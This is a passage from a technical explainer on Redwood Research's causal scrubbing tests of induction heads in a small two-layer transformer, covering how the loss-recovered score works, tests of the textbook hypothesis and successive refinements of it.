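Suppose that "ley" follows "urs" with a bigram probability of 0.1, and that "urs" has occurred twice in the text so far, both times followed by "ley". The initial odds are 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 1, the two matches multiply the odds by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, which gives

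$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{7.39}{9} \approx 0.82, \qquad p' \approx 0.45$$

If "ley" does come next, the loss falls from 2.30 under the bigram heuristic to 0.80 under the induction heuristic.

The adjustment can also make the prediction worse. If "urs" had twice been followed by some other token and "ley" now came next, the probability of "ley" would drop to about 0.015 and the loss would rise from 2.30 to 4.21. In a text with no earlier "urs", the two heuristics give the same prediction.

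For each token A, the researchers averaged both losses over every occurrence of A in the corpus. They put A on the whitelist if the bigram loss exceeded the induction loss by more than a small threshold. If the two cases above were the only ones, induction would have to be right about 56% of the time to match the bigram loss on average, because a wrong prediction raises the loss by more than a right one lowers it. A token therefore qualifies only if it recurs within texts and tends to have the same successor when it does. A fragment of a surname is a likely candidate, but a word such as "the" is not, because its successor is different almost every time.

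Chan and colleagues guess that other ways of choosing the whitelist would give much the same results. They also point out that testing a hypothesis on a subset of tokens is equivalent to testing, on the whole dataset, a weaker hypothesis that makes no claims about the remaining tokens.

### Keeping the examples where induction fails

The selection depends only on the last token of the context. Redwood did not check whether that token had occurred earlier in the text, or whether the next token was the one induction would predict.

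A text quoted by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrates the difference. It mentions the Newport Folk Festival and, a few words later, the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. If "Newport" is on the whitelist, this example stays in the dataset, as it would if the text had mentioned the Folk Festival again.

Removing examples where the repetition does not continue would have changed the question. In ordinary text, a model cannot predict with certainty whether a repetition will continue, so a good induction head has to raise the probability of B by a suitable amount. On a dataset where every repetition continued, the best possible head would always raise that probability as much as possible, and any part of the mechanism that restrains the head would look useless or even harmful.

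Chan and colleagues discuss the same danger in another context. A component that inhibits a heuristic only hurts performance on inputs where the heuristic is right, so a hypothesis that ignores the component can appear better than it is. They don't expect this problem when the test uses the loss on the model's training distribution. Redwood's dataset differs slightly from that distribution, but the next tokens after any given context occur as often as they do in ordinary text.

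The whitelist still favours the textbook hypothesis because it selects tokens where induction helps most. When Redwood scored the same experiments on all tokens, the hypotheses recovered less of the loss, probably because more of the two heads' contribution on other tokens comes from something other than induction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different measure of error. One of their refined hypotheses left about a quarter of the heads' effect unexplained on the whitelisted tokens, but roughly half on the full dataset.

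### Turning losses into percentages

The score uses two reference losses. The first is the intact model's loss on the selected examples, 0.160. For the second, Redwood replaced the outputs of heads 1.5 and 1.6 with their outputs on the partner sequence and ran the rest of the model on the original text, which raised the loss to 0.213.

The difference, 0.053, is what the model loses when its two induction heads supply information about the wrong text. It amounts to a third of the intact model's loss, so the heads matter a good deal for these tokens. Each hypothesis then receives a score according to how much of the difference it closes:

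$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.213 - 0.160} \times 100\%$$

Here $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the experimenter makes every swap the hypothesis permits. The textbook hypothesis scored 35%, which implies a loss of $0.213 - 0.35 \times 0.053 \approx 0.194$. Each percentage point corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.0005.

| Loss recovered | Approximate loss | Meaning |
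|---|---|---|
| −10% | 0.218 | worse than resampling both heads entirely |
| 0% | 0.213 | no better than resampling both heads entirely |
| 35% | 0.194 | the textbook hypothesis |
| 86% | 0.167 | one of the refined hypotheses |
| 100% | 0.160 | as good as the intact model |
| 110% | 0.155 | better than the intact model |

The published losses are surprisingly low. A loss of 0.160 corresponds to a probability of about 0.85 for the correct token, which two attention layers are unlikely to achieve on web text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same selection of tokens and report that resampling the two heads changed the loss by an average absolute value of 0.907 per token. If the losses before and after averaged 0.160 and 0.213 per selected token, that change could not exceed their sum, 0.373, because losses are never negative.

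The most likely explanation is that Redwood's figures are averages on a reduced scale, for instance because positions outside the whitelist count as zeros. This would not affect the percentages, because a factor that shrinks every loss equally cancels in the formula.

### Scores below zero and above one hundred

The percentage can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Redwood Research warns in the appendix to its method post that the percentage "is not very meaningful as a fraction" and describes it as an aid for comparing losses.

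The score can be negative because partial scrubbing can raise the loss above 0.213, its value when both heads are entirely resampled. A partly scrubbed head receives a mixture of two texts, which might lead it to promote a wrong token more strongly than it would on the partner sequence alone.

A score above 100% requires the scrubbed model to predict better than the intact one. In the Newport text, for example, scrubbing part of the input to head 1.5 made the model worse at induction, so it gave less weight to "Folk" and had a lower loss on "Jazz". If scrubbing under some hypothesis removed mostly influences that made predictions worse, the average loss could fall below the intact model's 0.160.

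The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If scrubbing a head moves probability from "Folk" to "Blues" when the next token is "Jazz", the model's prediction changes but its loss and the score do not. A hypothesis can therefore leave out any computation that only redistributes probability among the wrong answers without changing its score.

### Other measures with similar names

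Redwood sometimes says that a hypothesis "explains" a percentage of the loss, meaning a percentage of the 0.053 difference in loss between the two reference points. The textbook hypothesis's 35% is therefore not a share of the whole model's performance. Every experiment runs the token embeddings, the other six heads in layer 1 and the direct contributions of layer 0 to the output on the original text, so these parts keep working even when a hypothesis scores 0%. A hypothesis that scored 100% would account only for the contribution of heads 1.5 and 1.6, not for how the other parts predict the next token.

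The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues is also a difference between losses, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. It describes a single intact model and involves no hypothesis or swaps, so a model can score very well even if no one knows how its heads work. They chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily" and found that other choices led to the same conclusions. Redwood's test sequences end at 300 tokens, which is too short to calculate this score.

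The easiest measure to confuse with Redwood's score has the same name. The appendix by Redwood Research defines "% loss recovered" formally, and says that both sets of experiments, on induction heads and on the parenthesis checker, use the definition. In the notation used here, it is

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{intact}}} \times 100\%$$

The formula has the same form as the one for the induction experiments but a different zero point, $L_{\text{shuffled}}$. The experimenter computes this loss by pairing the model's outputs with the correct answers to other inputs, because someone who had no idea how the model worked could only propose that its inputs and outputs are unrelated. This loss is higher than that of a well-calibrated guess made without any information, because the model is often confident in answers that are now wrong.

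For the parenthesis checker, Chan and colleagues report a loss of 0.0003 for the intact model and 4.30 with shuffled answers. Their full hypothesis gave a loss of 1.22, which recovers 72% of the difference and so scores 72%. In the induction experiments they refer to the same formal definition, but measure everything against the 0.053 gap, where a score of zero corresponds to a model that is still mostly intact.

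The score depends heavily on the choice of zero point. Suppose, as a made-up example, that shuffling the answers in the induction experiments gave a loss of 1.0 on the published scale. Under the formal definition, resampling both induction heads entirely would then score 94%, and the textbook hypothesis would score 96% instead of 35%. Comparing the textbook hypothesis's 35% with the parenthesis checker's 72% therefore does not show which explanation is better.

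## The standard account under test

The textbook hypothesis makes separate claims about the values, queries and keys of an induction head, so the overall score of 35% does not show which claim is wrong. Redwood tested each claim alone before testing them together. In each single-claim test, the researchers replaced only what that claim treats as irrelevant with its counterpart from the partner sequence, and left the other two inputs to heads 1.5 and 1.6 unchanged. They did this to both heads at the same time, so each score describes the pair.

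### Values from the embeddings: 90%

Under the textbook hypothesis, the outputs of the eight layer 0 heads at "ley" make no difference to what an induction head copies from there. Redwood kept the embedding from the original text and took all eight outputs from the partner sequence. Leaving out layer norm, and with a tilde again marking the partner sequence, the scrubbed value is

$$v_j = W_V\Big(e_j + \sum_h \tilde{o}_j^{\,h}\Big)$$

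The queries and keys came from the original text, so the two heads attended to the same positions as in the intact model, and only the content they copied could change.

This test recovered 90% of the loss. Redwood called the claim "somewhat incorrect", but it is the most accurate of the three. The result fits the small effect that Elhage and colleagues found when they tested the values, because they measured the loss of the whole model. A tenth of the contribution of two heads would be hard to notice there.

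### Queries from the embeddings: 51%

Redwood tested the claim about the queries with the same substitution, now at the position of the current token:

$$q_i = W_Q\Big(e_i + \sum_h \tilde{o}_i^{\,h}\Big)$$

The keys and values came entirely from the original text. The test recovered 51% of the two heads' benefit, so about half disappears when the layer 0 contribution to their queries comes from the wrong text.

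Expanding the attention score into its 81 terms shows how poorly the textbook hypothesis explains this result. Nine of the terms pair the embedding of the current token with some part of the key, and all nine keep their original inputs. One of these is the match between "urs" and the record of "urs" at "ley", the only term that is necessary under the hypothesis. The other 72 terms pair a layer 0 output from the partner sequence with an original part of the key, and they would not affect the loss if the hypothesis were right.

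The test concerns the route by which information reaches the query, not the information itself. Suppose a layer 0 head attends only to the current token. At the second "urs", its output is a transformed copy of the embedding of "urs", with no information about other tokens. The test still takes this output from the partner sequence because it comes from layer 0. If the partner has " Barcelona" at that position, the query becomes a mixture of "urs" and a transformed " Barcelona", and the induction head may attend to the wrong place. The 51% result therefore refutes the claim that the queries come only from the embedding by the direct route, but it does not show whether they also depend on tokens other than the current one.

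### Keys from the previous-token head: 79%

The claim about keys is harder to test because it both names a head and describes what that head does. The obvious experiment would keep the whole output of head 0.0 and take the embedding and the outputs of the other seven layer 0 heads from the partner sequence. A high score would show that the induction heads rely on head 0.0 for their keys, but not that head 0.0 acts as a previous-token head. Head 0.0 sometimes attends to the current token or to the start of the text, and anything useful it picked up there would count in favour of the hypothesis.

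Redwood tested a stronger version, which adds two claims about head 0.0:

- The way its attention varies from text to text does not matter.
- Only the token one position back matters for what it copies.

Redwood split the head's output at position $j$, $\sum_k A_{jk} W_O W_V e_k$, into the term for the previous position and the terms for all other positions, then computed

$$\hat{o}_j = \tilde{A}_{j,\,j-1}\, W_O W_V\, e_{j-1} \;+ \sum_{k \le j,\; k \ne j-1} \tilde{A}_{jk}\, W_O W_V\, \tilde{e}_k$$

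All the attention weights are the ones head 0.0 has on the partner sequence. The only thing that comes from the original text is $e_{j-1}$, the embedding of the previous token. In practice, two masks make the split. One keeps only the entries of the attention pattern just below the main diagonal, and the other keeps every remaining entry on or below the diagonal. The scrubbed key is then

$$k_j = W_K\Big(\tilde{e}_j + \hat{o}_j + \sum_{h \ne 0.0} \tilde{o}_j^{\,h}\Big)$$

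At the first "ley", the key still contains a record of "urs", but its strength depends on how much head 0.0 attends to the previous token from the same position in the partner sequence. That weight might be 0.9 for one partner but only 0.3 for a partner with a token there like " Barcelona", from which head 0.0 attends substantially to the start marker. The record of "urs" would then be a third as strong. (Both weights are made up for illustration.) The rest of the key, including the part that the embedding of "ley" normally supplies, comes from the partner.

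The test recovered 79%. This is a fairly good result for such a restrictive hypothesis, since the keys retain nothing from the original text except the previous token. The score does not show how much of the missing 21% comes from head 0.0's irregular attention and how much from the embedding and the other seven heads.

An earlier experiment at Redwood suggests that a head attending only to the previous token would do almost as well as a real previous-token head. In two-layer attention-only transformers, Redwood replaced the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token. This recovered 99% of the difference in loss caused by ablating the head. Redwood researcher Adam Scherlis described the experiment in a comment that accompanies the March 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues.

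The 99% and 79% results are compatible. The idealised head always attended to the previous token, whereas attention weights from a partner sequence can be low where they need to be high for the original text. The earlier experiment also left the other inputs to the keys in place, so it is not evidence that the induction heads work without them.

### All three at once: 35%

For the joint test, Redwood made all of these substitutions in the same run.

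| Test | What the queries keep from the original text | What the keys keep | What the values keep | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | everything | everything | embedding | 90% |
| Queries | embedding | everything | everything | 51% |
| Keys | everything | previous token, through head 0.0 | everything | 79% |
| Joint | embedding | previous token, through head 0.0 | embedding | 35% |

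Only the joint test covers the whole account. Testing the three inputs separately can mislead, as in the toy model with components A and B, because each test leaves the other two inputs unchanged. Those inputs still carry information that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, and this information can compensate for what the test removes.

The query test leaves the keys intact, so it preserves the term of the attention score that matches the query's embedding with some other layer 0 head's contribution to the key. The key test leaves the queries intact, so it preserves, at least in part, the term that matches a layer 0 contribution to the query with the record of the previous token. The joint test preserves neither term, so a head that used both could do reasonably well in each separate test and much worse in the joint one.

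Unlike the separate tests, the joint test includes terms computed from the partner sequence alone. These terms can make the head attend to positions where the partner sequence repeats, and the head then copies whatever token the original text has there.

Even so, the damage from the three substitutions is less than the sum of its parts. The separate tests lost 10, 49 and 21 percentage points. If these losses simply added up, the joint score would be 20%. Multiplying the three scores gives a much closer estimate:

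$$0.90 \times 0.51 \times 0.79 \approx 0.36$$

The product would be exact if each substitution left a fixed share of the benefit remaining after the others. The method does not guarantee this, and a head with two interchangeable sources of information would violate it badly. The close agreement suggests that the joint score comes mainly from three separate errors accumulating, with no large additional failure that appears only when the substitutions are combined.

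The 35% may also overstate how well the account explains the way the head finds "ley". At the zero point of the scale, the heads copy tokens from the partner sequence, whereas in the joint test they copy tokens from the original text, wherever they attend. Words that have already occurred in a text are more likely to occur again, so even poorly aimed attention could improve the prediction somewhat. Measuring this effect separately would require another test, with values from the original text but queries and keys entirely from the partner sequence.

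### The largest error is in the simplest part

The claim about the queries is the least accurate, even though the queries require no operation comparable to the one-token shift in the keys, and it accounts for most of the joint failure. If the claims about keys and values had been exactly right, the joint test would have given the same 51% as the query test.

The separate scores rank the three claims by accuracy, not the three inputs by importance. They do not show that layer 0 matters more for the queries than for the keys, because the query test removes every layer 0 contribution from the original text, whereas the key test keeps the most important one, the record of the previous token. Without that record, the heads might lose most of their ability to find repeated text, but Redwood did not report a test that scrubs it alone.

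The results did not greatly surprise Redwood's researchers. They also described the experiment to some of the Anthropic researchers who worked on the Olsson et al. paper and asked them to guess how much of the loss it would recover. Redwood reports that the guesses were roughly right but gives no individual figures, so this is only an anecdote. Still, people who believed that the two-head circuit was the whole mechanism should have guessed close to 100%.

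### Whether the earlier papers made these claims

Each claim in the textbook hypothesis contains the word "only". The claim that no path matters except the one from the previous-token head to the keys is stronger than the claim that this path exists and matters. A researcher can support the weaker claim by finding the path in the weights, or by cutting it and observing that the loss rises. Supporting the stronger claim requires scrubbing everything else, as Redwood did. The hypothesis can score low on such a test even if the path is indispensable, because other paths may also matter.

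For one model, Elhage and colleagues made something close to the exclusive claim. They wrote that there appeared to be "no significant V- or Q-composition" in it, which means that layer 0 outputs contribute little to the values or queries of later heads. They also described its induction heads as "totally reliant" on a previous-token head for deciding where to attend. But a head can depend completely on one input and still need others, so this description does not imply exclusivity. On the keys, they were less strict than Redwood's test. Their previous-token head also attended somewhat to the current token and to the token two back, and Redwood's mask would replace both contributions.

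Both papers were more cautious about induction heads in general. Olsson and colleagues wrote that only the most basic induction heads use "pure K-composition", in which only the keys draw on an earlier head. They added that more complex heads can match on more than one preceding token and that, as heads become more sophisticated, "they also shift query information", meaning that an earlier head brings information about other tokens into the query. Such a head should do badly in Redwood's query test.

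The 51% shows that Q-composition is far from negligible in Redwood's model. It does not contradict the view that Q-composition matters less than K-composition, because no test fully compared the two.

Olsson and colleagues came closest to an exclusive claim when discussing the keys, where they considered information about the attended token itself "quite irrelevant" to the attention pattern. The key test scrubs the direct route for this information along with much else. Its score of 79% is consistent with the token playing some role or none.

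Before it developed these tests, Redwood had seen signs that induction heads in its own models were more complicated than the standard account. According to Scherlis's comment, the heads roughly fit Anthropic's description, and the matching came mostly from K-composition with the previous-token head. But restricting an induction head's attention to the first token and exact one-token matches recovered only 65% of the loss difference. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

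That experiment imposed the attention pattern directly, so how the head formed its queries and keys did not matter. Even a head that carried out the textbook procedure perfectly would have fallen well short of the real one. The figures may come from a different model and are on a different scale from the 35%, so they cannot be meaningfully subtracted from it. They still suggest that the textbook hypothesis fails partly because it describes the wrong attention pattern, and not only because it leaves out some of the routes that produce the right one.

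Chris Olah, who worked on both Anthropic papers, later objected in an online discussion that people kept citing Redwood's findings as evidence against the first paper. He wrote that his group had always thought induction heads could match longer patterns, but had believed the heads in their own two-layer model used a single matching term. He said they chose that model because it seemed the simplest available case, not because it was representative. Olah conceded that the paper had not been very clear about this, and that the software bug had led the group to misunderstand the model's heads.

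The textbook hypothesis therefore reasonably describes what Elhage and colleagues believed about one model, apart from the stricter condition on the keys, but it does not fairly represent what either paper claimed about induction heads in general. Redwood's test used a different model from Anthropic's, so it could not have refuted the claim about Anthropic's model. It does refute the simplified version that many people took from the papers, but only for Redwood's model. Redwood Research describes the purpose of the work modestly, as measuring the mechanisms behind induction heads more precisely than the Anthropic paper had.

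Olah also argued that Redwood had mostly refined the account of what its induction heads do and had not shown that they do many unrelated things. He compared the error to describing a neuron as a detector of golden retrievers and later learning that it responds to the floppy ears of several breeds. The description was wrong, but the neuron still does one job. The four scores are compatible with this view but cannot establish it, because a swap can raise the loss by the same amount whether it removes a more elaborate form of induction or an unrelated function.

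## The refinements and what each one adds

Redwood revised the textbook hypothesis five times. Each time, the researchers guessed what useful information the previous test had scrubbed away, then changed the experiment to preserve it. They got their ideas mostly from attention patterns, including those of the scrubbed model. The model, the texts and the two reference losses stayed the same, so the scores are directly comparable.

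One formula covers most of the changes. Write $M^h = W_O^h W_V^h$ for the matrix with which layer 0 head $h$ transforms each token it attends to. Let $S$ be the set of positions whose tokens matter under the hypothesis. The scrubbed output of the head at position $i$ is then

$$\hat{o}_i^{\,h}(S) = \sum_{k \in S} \tilde{A}^h_{ik}\, M^h e_k \;+ \sum_{k \notin S} \tilde{A}^h_{ik}\, M^h \tilde{e}_k$$

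Only the tokens in $S$ come from the original text. The other tokens and all the attention weights come from the partner sequence. The textbook test of the keys applied this formula only to head 0.0, with the previous position as the sole member of $S$.

### Refinement 1: every layer 0 head, at its usual strength

Many layer 0 heads attend substantially to the current token. Suppose a head gives the current token a weight of 0.3. The residual stream at "ley" then contains both the embedding $e$ of "ley" and $0.3\,M^h e$, a transformed copy of it. An induction head learns its value matrix on this sum, so the matrix probably works better on the sum than on the embedding alone. The textbook test of the values replaced the copy with $0.3\,M^h \tilde{e}$, a transformed copy of an unrelated token. This damages the value even though the original copy contained no information beyond the identity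 of "ley".

Redwood therefore let all eight layer 0 heads contribute to the queries, keys and values, but only in a fixed way. In the queries, each head keeps the current token from the original text ($S = \{i\}$). In the values it keeps the attended token ($S = \{j\}$), and in the keys it keeps the token before the attended one ($S = \{j-1\}$). The change to the keys accounts for heads other than 0.0 that give part of their attention to the previous token. Because the attention weights come from the partner sequence, the induction heads cannot use any link between the layer 0 attention on a particular text and the next token in that text.

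The query score rose from 51% to 76%, the key score from 79% to 86% and the value score from 90% to 97%. Together the three changes recovered 62%, compared with 35% for the textbook hypothesis. This is the largest joint gain of any refinement.

The textbook test left open whether the queries depend on tokens other than the current one or only receive the current token by more than one route. In refinement 1, the queries still contain nothing from the original text except the current token, yet they recover 25 of the missing 49 points. About half of the apparent error therefore arose because the textbook test left out some of the routes by which the current token reaches the queries. Most of the error in the values has a similar cause, since they need only the attended token but receive it partly through layer 0.

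Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a similar change in what appears to be the same model. They computed the query from a spliced text, which takes the current token from the original text and every other token from a second text. This lets the layer 0 heads adjust their attention to the current token, which Redwood's experiment prevents. Their scores are based on the average absolute change in loss per token. The query score rose from 48.7% to 72.6%, and the value score rose from 64.1% to 86.2%.

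Their key score rose only slightly, from about 53% to 56%. But their first key hypothesis was looser than Redwood's, since it let head 0.0 pass along any earlier token. The revision added the other seven heads but also excluded every token before the previous one. They took the small net gain as a sign that those earlier tokens had been useful.

Redwood's seven-point gain in the keys indicates that head 0.0 is not the only source of information about the previous token. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same in another transformer, which has three previous-token heads in one layer and several induction heads in the next. In ablation experiments, each of the three alone was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. The paper describes the wiring as many-to-many and the previous-token heads as redundant, whereas the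 textbook circuit has only one head of each kind.

### Refinement 2: a window of three tokens

The scores for queries and keys were still well short of 100%, and Redwood had two guesses about the cause. The first was that an induction head might respond more strongly when two tokens match instead of one, so that XAB … XA produces more attention to B than AB … A does. In the Dursley text, the final "urs" follows " D", and so does the "urs" before the first "ley". A head that matches both tokens is less likely to attend to whatever follows an "urs" in some other word. The second guess was that the head's attention also depends on B itself, and that the head performs induction only for certain B tokens.

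A two-token match is impossible under the textbook hypothesis. The embedding of the second "urs" contains no trace of the " D" before it, so a layer 0 head has to bring a record of " D" into the query. Another record of " D" has to reach the key at "ley" from two positions back. The attention score then gains a term that pairs the two records:

$$\big(\text{record of } x_{i-1} \text{ at } i\big)^{T}\, W_Q^T W_K\, \big(\text{record of } x_{j-2} \text{ at } j\big)$$

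For both queries and keys, Redwood enlarged the set $S$ to the current token and the two before it, and kept the direct path from the embedding. The values stayed as in refinement 1. The query score rose to 87%, the key score to 91% and the joint score to 76%.

The researchers tried other sets of positions and found that three tokens for both inputs was the smallest choice that captured nearly all of the effect, though they gave no scores for the alternatives. This choice doesn't correspond exactly to a longer match, because in induction the key lags one token behind. The query's current token matches the key's previous token, and the query's previous token matches the key's token two back. The query's token two back would have to match the key's token three back, which is outside the window. If that query token is useful, it must contribute less directly, such as through a loose match between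 neighbouring positions.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used windows that line up exactly. They kept the same three tokens in the query, but for the key they kept the three tokens before B, not B itself. This allowed a full three-token match but prevented the head from selecting B by its identity. They found that three tokens was the shortest window that performed well, and their joint score rose from 48.6% to 55.2%. They also identified head 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens, as a likely source of the extra information.

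They next allowed the keys of head 1.5 to include B, which raised the joint score by another 18 points, to 73.5%. They attribute this to head 1.5 combining induction with what they call parroting, attending to earlier tokens that are likely to recur whatever preceded them. Including the attended token's identity therefore raised the score more than the longer match did, at least in this order of testing.

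Redwood's refinement 2 added both kinds of information to the keys at once, so the rise from 86% to 91% does not measure longer matching alone. Parroting probably accounts for less of the rise than Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' figures might suggest, because they averaged over all tokens, while Redwood selected tokens after which induction helps.

### Longer matches in other models

Redwood's earlier experiment with idealised attention patterns, which Adam Scherlis described in his comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues, had already given some evidence of longer matches. Later studies found the same behaviour in other transformers and explained in more detail how a model can produce it.

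*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) examines a deeper transformer trained on sequences from randomly generated automata. Heads in two successive layers each attend to the previous token. The second head copies forward what the first collected, so the vector at each position then contains information about the two tokens before it. A head in a later layer attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the latest two tokens. On a sequence of the form ABC … AB, it attends to C.

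A two-layer model can't build this chain because it has only one layer before the induction head. Its layer 0 heads have to work in parallel, with different heads supplying tokens from different distances or one head blending several recent tokens. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) offers some indirect support for this. Attention-only transformers with three heads per layer learned to predict from the previous two tokens, after long plateaus where they first used no preceding tokens and then only one. Models with one head per layer never used more than one preceding token. The paper leaves the reason for future work, but a shortage of layer 0 heads would explain it.

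The most detailed account comes from D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. They proved that a two-layer transformer can match contexts of length $k$ with $k$ heads in the first layer, each of which copies the token at one particular distance, and a single head in the second. For a context of two tokens, the attention from the last position $T$ to an earlier position $j$ is proportional to

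$$\exp\!\big(\beta_1\,[x_T = x_{j-1}] + \beta_2\,[x_{T-1} = x_{j-2}]\big)$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much each match counts. For example, if $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, a position where both tokens match gets a weight of about 20. A match on only the latest token gives 7.4, a match on only the older token gives 2.7, and no match gives 1.

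This is a precise version of Redwood's guess that the heads respond more strongly to XAB … XA. A model might learn such a rule because exact two-token matches are rare in a short text, so a head that relied only on them would often have no evidence to use. Until one appears, partial matches support a weaker prediction. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are very large, partial matches lose their influence wherever an exact match exists.

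D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences of five symbols, in which each symbol depends on the two before it. They found the predicted circuit, in which first-layer heads copy the tokens one and two positions back and a second-layer head spreads its attention over full and partial matches. The circuit appeared even in a standard transformer with an MLP. When the researchers used data in which contexts with the same most recent symbol tended to have similar successors, the trained models weighted a match on that symbol more heavily than a match on the older one.

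The result shows that two layers are enough and that training can find the solution. But with only five symbols, every short pattern recurs constantly, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model trained on web text would rely on the same circuit.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention in existing language models on ordinary text. Averaged over all heads, attention to a token that follows an earlier two-token match is more than twice as high as attention to one that follows a one-token match, and it is higher still after a three-token match. In each of the 13 heads that the paper calls "reader heads", attention increases with the length of the match, for some by a factor of about ten between one token and two. These measurements involved no interventions, and the models are much larger than Redwood's. The results make it unlikely that longer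 matching is peculiar to one small model.

### Refinement 3: heads that attend to copies of the current token

Refinements 1 and 2 assume that variation in layer 0 attention between texts is unimportant. This assumption makes the test misleading for some heads. Heads 0.2 and 0.5 often attend almost entirely to occurrences of the current token, wherever they appear in the text, and head 0.1 does so to a lesser degree. Redwood calls these self-attending heads. They behave this way on most whitelisted tokens.

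Redwood illustrates the problem with a political text that contains the word " Democratic" several times. At its last occurrence, head 0.2 attends to all the copies. Its input at each of these positions is the same embedding $e_i$, since position vectors never enter the values. If $C$ is the set of positions with copies, and the attention weights on $C$ sum to one, the output is

$$\sum_{k \in C} A_{ik}\, M e_k = M e_i \sum_{k \in C} A_{ik} = M e_i$$

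The result is the same as if the head had attended only to the current token, no matter how it divides its attention among the copies.

The swap in refinement 2 nonetheless destroys this output. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the last " Democratic" stands at position 90. In the partner sequence, position 90 holds " Barcelona", with earlier copies at positions 35 and 70, and head 0.2 gives the three copies weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, in order of position. The scrubbed run uses these weights on the original text. Only position 90 lies within the three-token window, so positions 35 and 70 keep their tokens from the partner:

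$$\hat{o} = 0.3\, M e_{\text{Democratic}} + 0.7\, M \tilde{e}_{\text{Barcelona}}$$

Normally, the head outputs a pure copy of " Democratic" on one text and a pure copy of " Barcelona" on the other. The scrubbed head's output is mostly a copy of the wrong word. A low score on this test would show that the exact attention pattern is important in Redwood's sense, but not that the induction heads use the positions of the copies.

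Averaged over many texts, head 0.2 appears to attend mostly to the current position and a little to the start marker. The rest of its attention appears spread over all positions, because copies are about equally likely to occur anywhere. The average therefore also hides the fact that on a given text the head ignores nearly everything except the copies.

The previous-token head causes a similar problem whenever it attends to a position other than the previous one. Redwood therefore ran heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 entirely on the original text when forming the queries and keys, with their own attention and no restriction on positions. The query score rose to 98%, the key score to 97% and the joint score to 91%, the highest of the series. The value score stayed at 97% because Redwood had not changed how it treated the values.

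The other four layer 0 heads still used attention weights from the partner sequence, which evidently did little harm. One of them is head 0.6, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues connect with longer matches. The small effect would make sense if its attention depends mainly on distance, since the weights from another text would then be nearly the same.

### Refinement 4: a simpler description of the same heads

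Redwood was satisfied with 91% as a score but not with the hypothesis that earned it, because half of the layer 0 heads could contribute anything at all to the queries and keys. The " Democratic" example suggests a more definite claim, that a self-attending head contributes what it would contribute if it always attended to the current token alone. To test this, the researchers applied the rewrite $a = b + (a - b)$ to heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, with $b_i = M^h e_i$ as the estimate. Each of these heads then contributes to the queries

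$$\hat{o}_i^{\,h} = M^h e_i + \big(\tilde{o}_i^{\,h} - M^h \tilde{e}_i\big)$$

For " Democratic" and " Barcelona", the swap now does no damage. The head produces a pure copy of " Barcelona" on the partner sequence, so the error there is zero and the scrubbed output is a pure copy of " Democratic". Everything else, including the keys, followed refinement 2.

The query score was 97%, compared with 87% in refinement 2 and 98% in refinement 3. Nearly all of what the self-attending heads contribute to the queries is therefore a copy of the current token, at least after the tokens Redwood selected. The heads also attend to other tokens. At " GOP", for instance, head 0.2 attends to " Democratic" and " Party". Redwood suspects that this serves "soft induction", in which seeing A followed by B makes tokens like B more likely after tokens like A. Whatever such attention adds to the queries belongs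 to the error term, and scrubbing that term lowered the score by at most about one percentage point.

The joint score was 86%, five points lower than in refinement 3. Most of the difference comes from the keys, whose score fell back from 97% to 91% because the researchers went back to treating them as in refinement 2.

Heads that attend to the current token also occur in small models other than Redwood's. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, sorted the heads of a two-layer attention-only language model by what they do. In layer 0, they found a head that strongly and systematically attends to the current token, along with previous-token heads and a group of heads that help predict common token sequences.

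It is less clear whether induction heads depend on it in the same way. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the keys of later heads can read the output of earlier ones, but Redwood's self-attending heads have their largest known effect on the queries. In the stage of training when induction heads form, the measured connection between their keys and the heads for common sequences begins to weaken. This suggests that the keys come to depend more selectively on layer 0 heads, even if they never depend on just one.

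### Why Redwood preferred the lower score

One hypothesis is clearly more specific than another if it permits all the same swaps and some additional ones. By this standard, the textbook hypothesis is the most specific of the first four, and refinements 1, 2 and 3 each permit fewer swaps than the hypothesis before them. The rise from 35% to 62%, 76% and 91% therefore reflects both a better description of the model and the smaller disturbance to the model in each successive experiment.

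Refinement 4 permits every swap that refinement 3 permits and many more, whereas the earlier refinements narrowed the set of permitted swaps. For a single query at position 200, for example, each of the eight layer 0 heads can draw on 200 tokens, which makes 1,600 contributions in total.

- **Refinement 2** keeps three tokens from the original text for each head, or 24 contributions.
- **Refinement 3** keeps all 200 tokens for four heads and three tokens for each of the others, or 812 contributions.
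- **Refinement 4** keeps one token for each of the three self-attending heads and three tokens for each of the other five, or 18 contributions.

Refinement 4 preserves fewer contributions to the query than refinement 2 but scores ten points higher on the queries. The improvement comes from a correct statement about what three heads do, not from leaving more of the original text in place, so it is better evidence of understanding than the jump to 91%.

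Redwood Research recommends this approach in general, starting with a broad hypothesis that fits the model's behaviour and then making its claims more specific while monitoring the score, which normally drops somewhat. Redwood has no common unit for score and specificity, so it is a matter of judgement that a more specific account of three heads is worth losing five points. A researcher who only needed to predict the model's loss could reasonably prefer refinement 3.

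### Refinement 5: when the previous-token head looks elsewhere

The keys were now the weakest part of the hypothesis. They still used head 0.0's attention on the partner sequence, which hurt performance whenever the head failed to attend to the previous token at a position where the original text required it. Redwood looked for a simple rule to predict these failures.

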